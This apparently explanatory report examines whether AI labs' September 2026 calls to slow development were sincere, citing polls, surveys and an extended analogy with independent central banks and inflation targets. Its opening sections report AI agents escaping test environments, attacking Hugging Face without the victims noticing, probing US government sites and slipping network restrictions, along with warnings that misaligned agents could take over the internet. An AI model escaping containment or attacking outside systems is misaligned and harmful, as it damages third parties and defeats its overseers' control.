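Credit was uncertain again in September 2026, when OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his dealings with OpenAI and the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Both projects used the proof checker Lean, as Fortnow describes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean can confirm each argument, but it cannot show where the ideas came from.

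Published proofs do not show how many attempts failed. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. The failures do not weaken any of the proofs, but a reader who wants to estimate the model's chance of solving the next problem should start from under 10%. Reporting only successes would do more damage to a safety claim, because if a lab published 372 attacks that its safeguards stopped, the number that got through would matter most.

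Even in mathematics, a checked result may be only weak evidence about a similar question. Aaronson fully accepted VP ≠ VNP, but it raised his confidence in P ≠ NP, a similar but more famous conjecture, only from 95% to 96%.

A theorem is less direct evidence for a warning about danger. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can grade every attempt, and nothing similar can grade a prediction that a model will help terrorists or escape control. Mathematical results can still affect security, as the attack on the HAWK signature scheme did, and a listener who doubts a lab's warning because its models seem weak should reconsider after a result like VP ≠ VNP. Suppose that listener saw a 30% chance that the models were as capable as the lab said, and a 10% chance of serious harm if they were. The chance of harm by this route would be 3%, and it would rise to 9% if the proofs raised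 the first number to 90%. The 10% depends on attackers, defences and the lab's own safeguards, and no proof checker can test it.

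## The calls to slow AI in September 2026 and who believed them

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down because they thought the dangers were growing too fast. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Polls that month found that most Americans shared the worry and distrusted the leaders of AI companies.

### From a resignation to a training pause

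In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its security tests and disclosed three escapes of its own. According to the Chinese news site Qianlong, the two companies affected did not notice until Anthropic told them.

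On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two labs were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). As Stanciuc explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

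Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Saturday, 12 September, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators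 work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies and then among governments. Altman and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, endorsed the essay.

Altman attended a UN Security Council session on AI on 23 September. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its newest models. On 20 September, an agent in a test environment had found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a company statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

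President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, records both remarks and discusses what the companies might gain, citing the money they and their investors stood to make from the coming share listings. Both labs had filed confidential papers for those listings by June. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) pointed out that they filed in the same two weeks that they published warnings about AI and released their most powerful models.

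### Three suspected motives

Critics have suggested several motives the labs might have for frightening people. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sorts these into advertising, distraction and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to serve itself at the public's expense.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI labs' warnings work as advertising. On this account, companies with enormous valuations have to be selling very powerful products, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. If labs warn for this reason, their warnings should come when they need money, focus on what the models can do, and leave out anything that makes the company look careless.

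The labs may have timed the calls to look powerful and safe to investors, but the timing is also consistent with sincere concern, since their models had been breaking into other people's computers since July. The content fits the investor explanation much less well. A company with that aim would hardly have its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan, or volunteer that its models had broken into two companies that hadn't noticed. OpenAI also admitted that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education said they had found no leak of private information and no damage. Serazio could answer that an escape also advertises a model's cunning. That is true of the attack on Hugging Face, but it is hard to apply to an agent that posted public documents in the wrong place.

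Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the charge of distraction to the Associated Press, complaining that people were discussing existential risk again while armies were already using AI systems to kill. If the labs are trying to change the subject, we would expect them to talk about remote catastrophes and avoid harms that have already happened, and we would expect public concern about those harms to fade.

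Amodei's essay doesn't follow that pattern on hacking, since the Hugging Face attack is one of its two main reasons for slowing down. Public concern hasn't moved as the theory predicts either. In a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans later that month, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Shoker's complaint can still be fair, because a debate about extinction may reduce news coverage of military AI whether or not anybody planned it.

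In the older version of the theory of regulatory capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, established companies ask for strict rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. In another version, companies use their influence to keep the rules weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and most of the interviewees feared weak regulation or none. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a way the industry gets what it wants. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy by then.

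Amodei asked governments to make every frontier company admit outside evaluators. That would burden Anthropic and its closest rivals but hardly affect a start-up, so it doesn't fit the older theory well. His proposed limits on the pace of progress fit better, because the leading company keeps its lead when everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some of the accusers also have something to gain, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation suits their own business.

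### How well Alexander's replies work

Alexander considers all three stories "clearly false", partly because experts with no stake in the labs are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. Alexander adds that several people risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

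The survey is good evidence that the labs did not invent the danger. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous can ignore Amodei and start from the survey. But we can learn little from it about Amodei's motives, because even an opportunist would rather repeat a warning that independent scientists support than one they would dismiss.

The survey also does not cover the claims that were new in September. In 2024 the researchers gave their opinions about AI's eventual dangers, whereas Amodei was saying that AI had sped up its own development since the summer and that the next year was critical. The labs held the best evidence for much of this. METR, the outside evaluator, had investigated the Hugging Face attack, but for the rest readers had to rely on the companies whose motives were in dispute.

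Alexander notes in a parenthesis that the third Turing Award winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. He hints that LeCun's business explains his calm. But a reader who discounts LeCun for that reason has to discount Amodei too, whose company is worth far more. The list of dozens of former employees who raised the alarm has a similar weakness. People who leave a lab and feel fine about AI do not make headlines, so readers can't tell from the list what share of leavers are alarmed.

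His second reason is better evidence about motive. In October 2013, Amodei debated at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. The September 2026 plan is recognisably the same idea.

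An invented example shows why the date of a warning matters. Of 100 heads of AI companies, 50 sincerely fear the technology. Ten of those 50 warned about it years before they had anything to sell, but only one of the other 50 did, because there was nothing to gain by it. A leader who gave such an early warning therefore has a 10 in 11 chance, or 91%, of being sincere. Shortly before a share listing, 45 of the sincere leaders and 35 of the others would issue a warning, so a warning at that point raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 56%.

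The argument has to be judged person by person, and one of Alexander's own stories weakens it for Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017 Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Brockman and Altman now call for coordinated limits. Brockman may have changed his mind in the nine years since, but his record doesn't support his credibility as Amodei's does.

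Alexander's remaining reply is that such plots would be incredibly stupid, because a company that tells people its product may kill them invites bans. The response in September supports him. Within a day of Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Still, a company would benefit from a successful share sale soon, while tighter rules would come later, if at all, and would apply to its rivals too. The president had refused to slow AI down, so a lab could call for strict rules with little fear of getting them. And if a lab wanted regulation in order to shape it, new rules would be the aim of the plot.

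### Sincere and self-interested at once

Coxon insisted in his posts that the fears were not a marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". This is the most serious objection to Alexander's argument, which mainly refutes the claim that the labs are faking. Few speakers are simply honest or dishonest. Someone who has believed in a danger since 2013 may still let the company's interests influence when they speak, how strongly they word the warning and what remedy they propose, and may not notice doing it. The head of a leading lab will probably find a remedy that preserves the lab's lead unusually convincing.

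Some of the history Serazio cites counts against his side. He opens with the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a moratorium on more powerful AI, and he notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment came between that letter and the latest panic. So people were giving the same warning when there was much less to sell. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Anthropic needed investors that year too, and if alarm were simply its way of raising money, it had an obvious reason to support the letter. A critic can reply that Anthropic was behind in 2023 and a pause would have kept it there.

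A sincere lab and a self-interested one would act differently only when slowing down puts the lab at a disadvantage to its rivals. Sacks recognized this when he told the labs to slow down and ask for nothing in return. Outsiders learn little from a lab's call for a joint slowdown, since a frightened lab and a leading lab acting out of self-interest would both make one. They learn more from OpenAI's September pause. According to Qianlong, the company said that it would abandon the training run in which the agent had escaped and start a new one. But OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and the pause followed an incident it would have had to deal with anyway.

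### What the polls found

Politico commissioned the poll closest to these events. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports most of the results, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds the share who saw little or no risk. Quinnipiac University released a national poll of adults on 30 September. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed in October with a poll described in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026).

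| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Politico | Why AI leaders warn that AI could kill everyone | About half: they believe it; 26%: marketing |
| Politico | What to do next | 48% pause, because AI is "good enough"; 31% keep developing it |
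| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

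These results depend heavily on wording. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned about a potential threat, so the 73% who were concerned do not necessarily expect extinction. Support for a pause also depends on whether the pollster offers a milder option. When the reported alternative was to carry on, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

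In the Politico poll, about 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only about half thought AI leaders believed their own warnings. At least 13% or so of the sample therefore saw such a risk without thinking the leaders were sincere, and the true share could be much larger. These figures support a more limited claim than Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The reported answers also treat belief and marketing as alternatives, so someone who agrees with Serazio that the warnings are both had to choose one or say that they didn't know.

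### Distrusting the speaker and accepting the message

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% of the sample must therefore have held both views, even though they look inconsistent. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 54%.

One reason is that people have sources other than the labs. By September they had been reading about rogue agents for two months, and they had grown up with the idea. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator*, the film in which robots come back and kill everybody. His greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone like him can ignore Anthropic's statements and still tell a pollster that AI is dangerous.

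Others may believe the labs' warnings because they distrust the labs. Sanders treated the warning as a confession when he said that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". People believe confessions from speakers they would not otherwise trust. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger, and that a lab would give such a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The warning then raises the listener's estimate to 50%. A second listener who also starts at 10%, but takes the warning for an advertisement that the lab would run 80% of the time without any danger, should raise their estimate only to 11%. The two can distrust the lab equally but disagree about whether the warning helps or hurts it.

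Distrust can also be a reason for the fear. How dangerous a powerful technology is depends partly on who controls it, so someone who thinks AI executives are reckless or greedy has more reason to worry about what they are building. This would also explain why 86% want independent standards, since people have more reason to want them if they see a danger and don't trust the companies to handle it. The question about trust was also broad. A person may believe Amodei about the danger and still not trust him to put safety ahead of Anthropic's profits, which is roughly the view Coxon took of his employer.

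### What a poll cannot show

A single poll records what people believe, but not what persuaded them. One woman might have put the risk of catastrophe at 2% in August, then raised it to 20% after reading Amodei's essay. Another might have said 20% for years without ever hearing of him. Both would probably tell Politico that the risk is moderate, although Amodei persuaded only the first.

Quinnipiac asked Americans in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September 53% thought it would, a share that had barely changed over six months that included the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay. This is weak evidence that the warnings failed to persuade, because a person can fear for humanity and still like what AI does for their own daily life.

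An experiment that varied the speaker would be far more informative. Researchers could give people the same warning and randomly attribute it to Amodei, a university scientist or an employee who had just resigned, while a fourth group read nothing. If the three groups that read the warning gave different estimates of the danger, only the name could explain it. None of the September polls reports a comparison like this. The experiment would not need many more people than Politico's poll. Dividing 2,064 respondents among the three speakers would put 688 in each group, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between any two. Researchers could also tell half the readers that the speaker's company was about to sell shares, to measure how much the suspected motive reduces belief in the warning.

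Even that experiment would only measure how people respond to a single reading. It could not show how they respond after years of warnings, when some may have stopped listening because they think the labs raise false alarms.

### Policymakers

Officials are a smaller and more powerful audience than the public, but they are no better able to check what a lab says. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 111 respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people still in government, and 93% had worked on AI policy. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but before the Hugging Face attack became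 public, so the results show what they thought before the events of September.

Officials were already worried, and 40% of those surveyed saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as ten million or more deaths, by 2050. A third expected humans to irreversibly lose control of AI within ten years. And 61% put the chance of a catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep America ahead in AI. Comparisons with Politico's respondents, who seem more alarmed, are unreliable because "moderate" has no number attached, and an official who said 5% might have called that moderate.

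The professionals' written answers bear more directly on how they treat labs' statements. One described a dependence on "industry voices" with "no independent capacity for evaluation". Another thought policymakers were poorly equipped to separate hype from technical reality, and a third warned that companies could exploit this ignorance to shape policy for profit. People in this position know they have to rely on the labs but can't tell how much to discount what they hear. If officials believe everything the labs say, they may base policy on a sales pitch. But the labs are also the best-informed source, and officials lose that information if they believe nothing.

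The institute chose the survey's 111 respondents, who cannot represent every official who deals with AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, helped to pay for the survey. One of the institute's directors said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, a strong claim given that the figure was one in three.

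Party made less difference to voters' belief in the danger than to their views on what to do about it. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. About 17% of each group thought it almost certain. Most Trump voters therefore took the danger more seriously than Trump did. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Of all adults, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought either party would handle it better.

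The first responses in Congress came from the left. Sanders said on 9 September that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Sanders had wanted AI safeguards before Coxon resigned, so his quoting the labs' warnings doesn't show that they changed his mind.

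Trump's actions were less dismissive than his language. In the week of the Security Council session, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought the dangers were a hoax. His administration was already testing some of the labs' models through a small federal agency. On 29 September he met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House. But a few days earlier he had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he meant to keep it there. A president could believe everything in Amodei's essay and still take that position if he feared falling behind China more than he feared the dangers of AI.

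## Independent central banks and inflation targets

A government that promises low inflation and also sets interest rates can break its promise whenever that suits it. From 1989, governments in New Zealand, Britain and elsewhere tried to make the promise more believable by giving their central banks a published inflation target and letting them set interest rates without asking ministers.

Left-of-centre parties made the change in both countries. Walsh (1997), in *The Old Lady of Threadneedle Street Gets Her Independence*, finds this consistent with theories of reputation. A government that people suspect of being soft on inflation gains most by letting an independent central bank set monetary policy, because their suspicion makes inflation harder to control.

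### The rules in New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand's Labour government passed its Reserve Bank Act in 1989. On 6 May 1997, five days after winning an election, Britain's new Labour government announced that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, would no longer have the final say on interest rates. Spiegel (1998) describes most of the terms of the British change in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*.

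| | New Zealand, 1989 law | Britain, from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the target | The finance minister and the bank's governor, in a published agreement | The Chancellor |
| Who decided how to meet it | The governor | A nine-member committee, by majority vote |
| Who judged success | The bank's board, which reported to the minister | The Bank of England's board, the Treasury and the House of Commons |
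| What the bank had to publish | A policy statement at least every six months | Minutes, votes and a quarterly inflation report |
| What followed a miss | The minister could have the governor dismissed | The governor had to write the Chancellor an open letter if inflation was more than one point off target |
| How ministers could override the bank | By a public order lasting up to a year | In "extreme circumstances" |

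New Zealand's first target was inflation of 3 to 5% over 1990, followed by 0 to 2% for 1993. Inflation there averaged about 10% from 1985 to early 1990 and 1.9% from mid-1990 to 2001, according to Ball and Sheridan's *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004). The governor, Don Brash, narrowly missed the target range in the mid-1990s but kept his job, and a new coalition government then widened the range to 0 to 3%. Sacking him over a few tenths of a point would have been harsh, but keeping him left it unclear how large a miss would get a governor dismissed.

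The governor of the Bank of England first had to write an open letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1% against a target of 2%. Khalaf (2022), in *The Bank of England's scorecard after 25 years of independence*, calculates that inflation averaged 2.1% over those 25 years, but that almost a third of monthly readings were below 1% or above 3%. Inflation then peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The main consequence of writing a letter is embarrassment, but the governor has to explain why inflation missed the target and when it should return, so readers can later check that account.

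### How investors reacted in May 1997

The British government sells ordinary bonds, which pay fixed sums in pounds, and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with retail prices. If an ordinary bond yields 7.5% and an index-linked one yields 3.6% on top of inflation, they return the same when inflation is about 3.9%. This break-even rate is roughly the inflation that investors expect, plus any extra return they want for the risk that inflation will be higher than they expect.

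Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, said people increasingly saw interest-rate decisions as "dominated by short-term political considerations", according to The Independent. Spiegel calculated the average inflation expected over the remaining life of three pairs of bonds, both before and after Brown's announcement.

| Bonds maturing in | 2 May | 6 May | Change | Change from 28 April to 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
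| 2001 | 3.60% | 3.45% | −0.15 points | −0.39 points |
| 2006 | 3.80% | 3.57% | −0.24 points | −0.55 points |
| 2016 | 3.85% | 3.51% | −0.34 points | −0.60 points |

Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, found a larger fall on the day, of 0.75 points. This is partly because they measured break-even inflation for a single year about a decade ahead, while Spiegel's averages include the next few years, for which investors' expectations changed least. Spiegel's figures imply that expected inflation for the decade from 2006 to 2016 fell by about 0.43 points. The remaining difference probably comes from the estimation methods.

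Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter point that day, but investors had expected at least that much. The election is harder to rule out as a cause, but break-even rates moved by only about a hundredth of a point between 1 and 2 May, as news of Labour's landslide came in. This suggests investors were reacting to the Bank's independence. Some had expected Labour to grant independence eventually, so the one-day fall may understate its full effect.

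Britain had already had an inflation target for more than four years when its central bank became independent in 1997. When the country left the European exchange-rate system in September 1992, break-even inflation a decade ahead jumped by about 2.5 points in a week. The government adopted a target of 2.5% a month later, and Gürkaynak and colleagues find no noticeable fall in response. Investors apparently gave little weight to a target that the politician who announced it could still ignore. Several years of low inflation may have made them readier to believe in the target by 1997, but the size of the one-day fall in break-even inflation after independence is good evidence that independence itself mattered. An AI lab's safety framework resembles the 1992 target if the lab writes the rules, judges whether it has met them and can change them.

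From 1998 to 2005 the British measure stayed between about 2 and 3% and hardly reacted to economic news. The American measure was about twice as variable and did react, and the US central bank had no published target at the time. In December 2003 the British government switched to a different price index, which in effect raised the target by a little under half a point. Break-even inflation rose by about 0.4 points, so investors seem to have taken the target almost literally.

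### Appointing someone who hates inflation

In the reputation models that began with Barro and Gordon, many rates of inflation can persist as long as everyone expects them. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, objects that nobody has explained how the public would settle on a good one. A year earlier he had proposed that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

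A small model shows the advantages and costs of his proposal. Let y be the percentage by which output is above or below normal:

y = π − πᵉ − s

Here π and πᵉ are actual and expected inflation, as before, and s is a shock that people could not foresee when they agreed wages, such as a jump in oil prices. The banker sees the shock and then chooses the inflation rate that minimizes

loss = Aπ² + (y − k)²

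A measures how much the banker dislikes inflation, and k is how far above normal the banker would like output to be, which is the source of the temptation to create surprise inflation. Solving for the banker's choice, and assuming that people predict it correctly on average, gives

π = k/A + s/(1 + A)

The first term is average inflation, and the second is the banker's response to the shock. A larger A reduces both. Suppose k is 4, the public's own A is 1, and shocks of +3 and −3 are equally likely.

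| Banker's dislike of inflation (A) | Average inflation | Inflation after a bad shock | Output after a bad shock | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as the public's | 4% | 5.5% | −1.5% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.6% | −2.4% | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | −3% | 9.0 |

The last column leaves out a constant that is the same for every banker. The banker with A = 4 reduces average inflation by three points but allows a deeper slump after an oil shock. A banker who tolerates no inflation allows an even deeper slump, and the public would be better off with the A = 4 banker. The public's ideal banker would be less strict if shocks were larger.

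Britain's override clause is a rough way to combine firmness with flexibility, because it lets ministers step in if a shock is exceptionally large. Spiegel warns that "extreme circumstances" is vague, and that ministers are most likely to use the clause when they disagree with the Bank, which is when its independence matters most.

### Paying for low inflation

In 1995 Carl Walsh proposed a contract between the government and the central banker. The banker can have the same preferences as the public but loses a fixed amount, in pay or standing, for each point of inflation. In the example, a penalty of 8 per point would lead a banker with A = 1 to choose inflation of s/2. Average inflation falls from 4% to zero. After a bad shock, inflation is 1.5% and output falls by 1.5%, the same fall as under an ordinary banker. The public's average loss is 4.5, lower than with any banker in the table.

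The contract avoids Rogoff's trade-off because each extra point of inflation adds 8 to the banker's penalty, whether or not there has been a shock. This cancels the constant temptation to inflate without changing how the banker responds to shocks. The trade-off returns if the penalty per point rises with the size of the miss, or if the governor can be fired for leaving a narrow range, as in New Zealand. A governor who expected to lose the job if inflation reached 2.1% might keep it at 2% even if that caused a recession.

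Walsh's contract would be hard to run. The government would have to know k to set the right penalty, and it would have to punish a governor for the inflation that follows an oil shock even if the governor handled the shock perfectly.

People also need to be able to tell a broken promise from bad luck. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, compares a bank that promises a fixed exchange rate, which everyone can see, with one that promises a rate of money growth, which people can only infer from inflation. The second bank will sometimes lose the public's trust after a run of bad luck even though it kept its word. Stokey shows that the exchange-rate promise can therefore be better even if it controls inflation less closely. Anyone can check whether a bank has hit its inflation target, but oil prices also affect inflation, so published minutes and votes help people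 judge whether the bank was trying to hit it.

### What central bankers think builds credibility

In 1998 Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, sent a questionnaire to the heads of 127 central banks and to 115 economists, most of them academics. *Central Bank Credibility* (Blinder, 2000) reports the replies of 84 central bankers and 53 economists. On a scale from 1 to 5, the central bankers rated the importance of credibility at 4.83 and the economists at 4.23. The top-ranked way for a bank to earn credibility was a record of keeping its word, while contracts like Walsh's and formal advance commitments did poorly. A later survey of private-sector economists, *Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks*, found that they also favoured a history of honesty, along with a high level of independence.

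These are opinions, and central bankers have an interest in recommending independence. But Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, shows what a strong record can do. It missed its announced money-growth target in 11 of 19 years and was still one of the most trusted central banks in the world, because nobody doubted that it would fight inflation. The European Central Bank (ECB), which opened in 1998, borrowed many of the Bundesbank's rules. In *Gradualism vs Cold Turkey*, Illing (1998) expected that the ECB would find it much harder to justify missed targets, because it had no record of its own.

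The central bankers also agreed, with an average score of about 4.1, that a more credible bank can reduce inflation with less harm to society. Blinder thinks the evidence clearly contradicts them. Two studies found that bringing inflation down caused larger losses of output in countries with more independent central banks. The studies used independence as a stand-in for credibility, which is hard to measure, so they do not settle the argument over how much Volcker's credibility mattered. But they suggest that a government cannot keep those losses small just by passing a law.

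### Countries that might have improved anyway

Inflation fell in most countries that adopted targets, but it also fell in countries that did not. Ball and Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s with 13 that had not. Between 1985 and the start of targeting, inflation averaged 5.8% in the first group and 3.7% in the second. Afterwards it averaged about 1.9% in both. Inflation fell by 2.2 percentage points more in the countries with targets.

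The targeting countries had also started with higher inflation. Unusually high inflation tends to fall whatever a government does, because it is partly the result of temporary bad luck, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Ball and Sheridan found that each extra point of inflation at the start was associated with an extra fall of 0.78 points later. The targeting countries had started 2.1 points higher, which accounts for about 1.65 points of their extra improvement. That leaves about 0.55 points for targeting, which could easily be due to chance. Long-term interest rates, which should fall if people expect less inflation, showed no benefit from targeting either.

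In a comment published with the paper, the economist Mark Gertler argued that high inflation may have led countries to adopt targets, and that the targets may then have brought inflation down. If so, adjusting for starting inflation would hide their effect. He also thought most of the countries without formal targets were following very similar policies. Petra Geraats, an economist at Cambridge University, argues that tests like Ball and Sheridan's are too weak to detect a real effect.

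These are good reasons not to call targets useless, but they do not show that targets work. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* finds that the credit given to targets "has run ahead of the evidence". The British bond prices do not contradict Ball and Sheridan, who tested the effect of having a target and date Britain's from 1993, because investors in 1997 were reacting to the Bank's independence.

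Bond investors are also an unusually attentive audience. In OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* (2026), a commentator disputes the economist Kalemli-Özcan's argument that the Fed's credibility did more than its rate rises to bring down American inflation between 2022 and 2024. She had argued that everyone knew the Fed would never tolerate a spiral of wages and prices. The commentator agrees that credibility mattered but doubts that ordinary workers and firms were thinking about the Fed, since surveys find that households base their expectations on things like petrol prices.

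### Who can take independence away

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation to break a promise, because a government that wants surprise inflation has no reason to enforce a contract against it. McCallum also argues that a central bank without a binding commitment can choose not to give in to the temptation and still respond to shocks.

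His critics reply that a government loses something by undoing the arrangement. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, show that the loss from sacking and replacing a central banker allows some economies to keep inflation at zero that otherwise could not. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, add that political institutions can make the contract slow or difficult to change. Suppose that surprise inflation is worth 50 to a government, as in the earlier Barro–Gordon example, and that the harm from overriding the bank, in lost votes and higher borrowing costs, is 60. The government leaves the bank alone, but overrides it if a recession raises the value of the surprise to 80. Delegation therefore helps, but it helps less when the government has more to gain from surprise inflation.

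Making a commitment slow to change can also help. If wage deals last one year and changing the law takes two, people can see the inflation coming and allow for it in the next deal. Anthropic, by contrast, may now publish a change to its safety framework on the day it takes effect.

Britain's law on central bank independence took effect in June 1998, more than a year after investors had lowered their inflation expectations. A government with a landslide majority could have abandoned the plan during that year, so investors presumably expected the embarrassment of a reversal to deter it.

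Turkey's central bank was legally independent and had a 5% inflation target, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three of its governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large rise in interest rates. The lira fell sharply when markets reopened, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

Central bankers have been harder to remove under American law. When President Trump announced in August 2025 that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, she sued, and the courts left her in office while they considered the case.

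Politicians can also pressure a central bank without dismissing anyone. Allianz Trade's *Central Bank Credibility as a risk* (2026), an insurer's analysis from September, points out that the US Treasury now influences financial conditions by choosing which debt to issue and buy back. In France, the idea of cancelling government debt held by the euro area's central banks has come up in the presidential campaign. Either policy could make a central bank's published promise on inflation harder to keep without changing the target.

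## Bank stress tests and drug-trial registries

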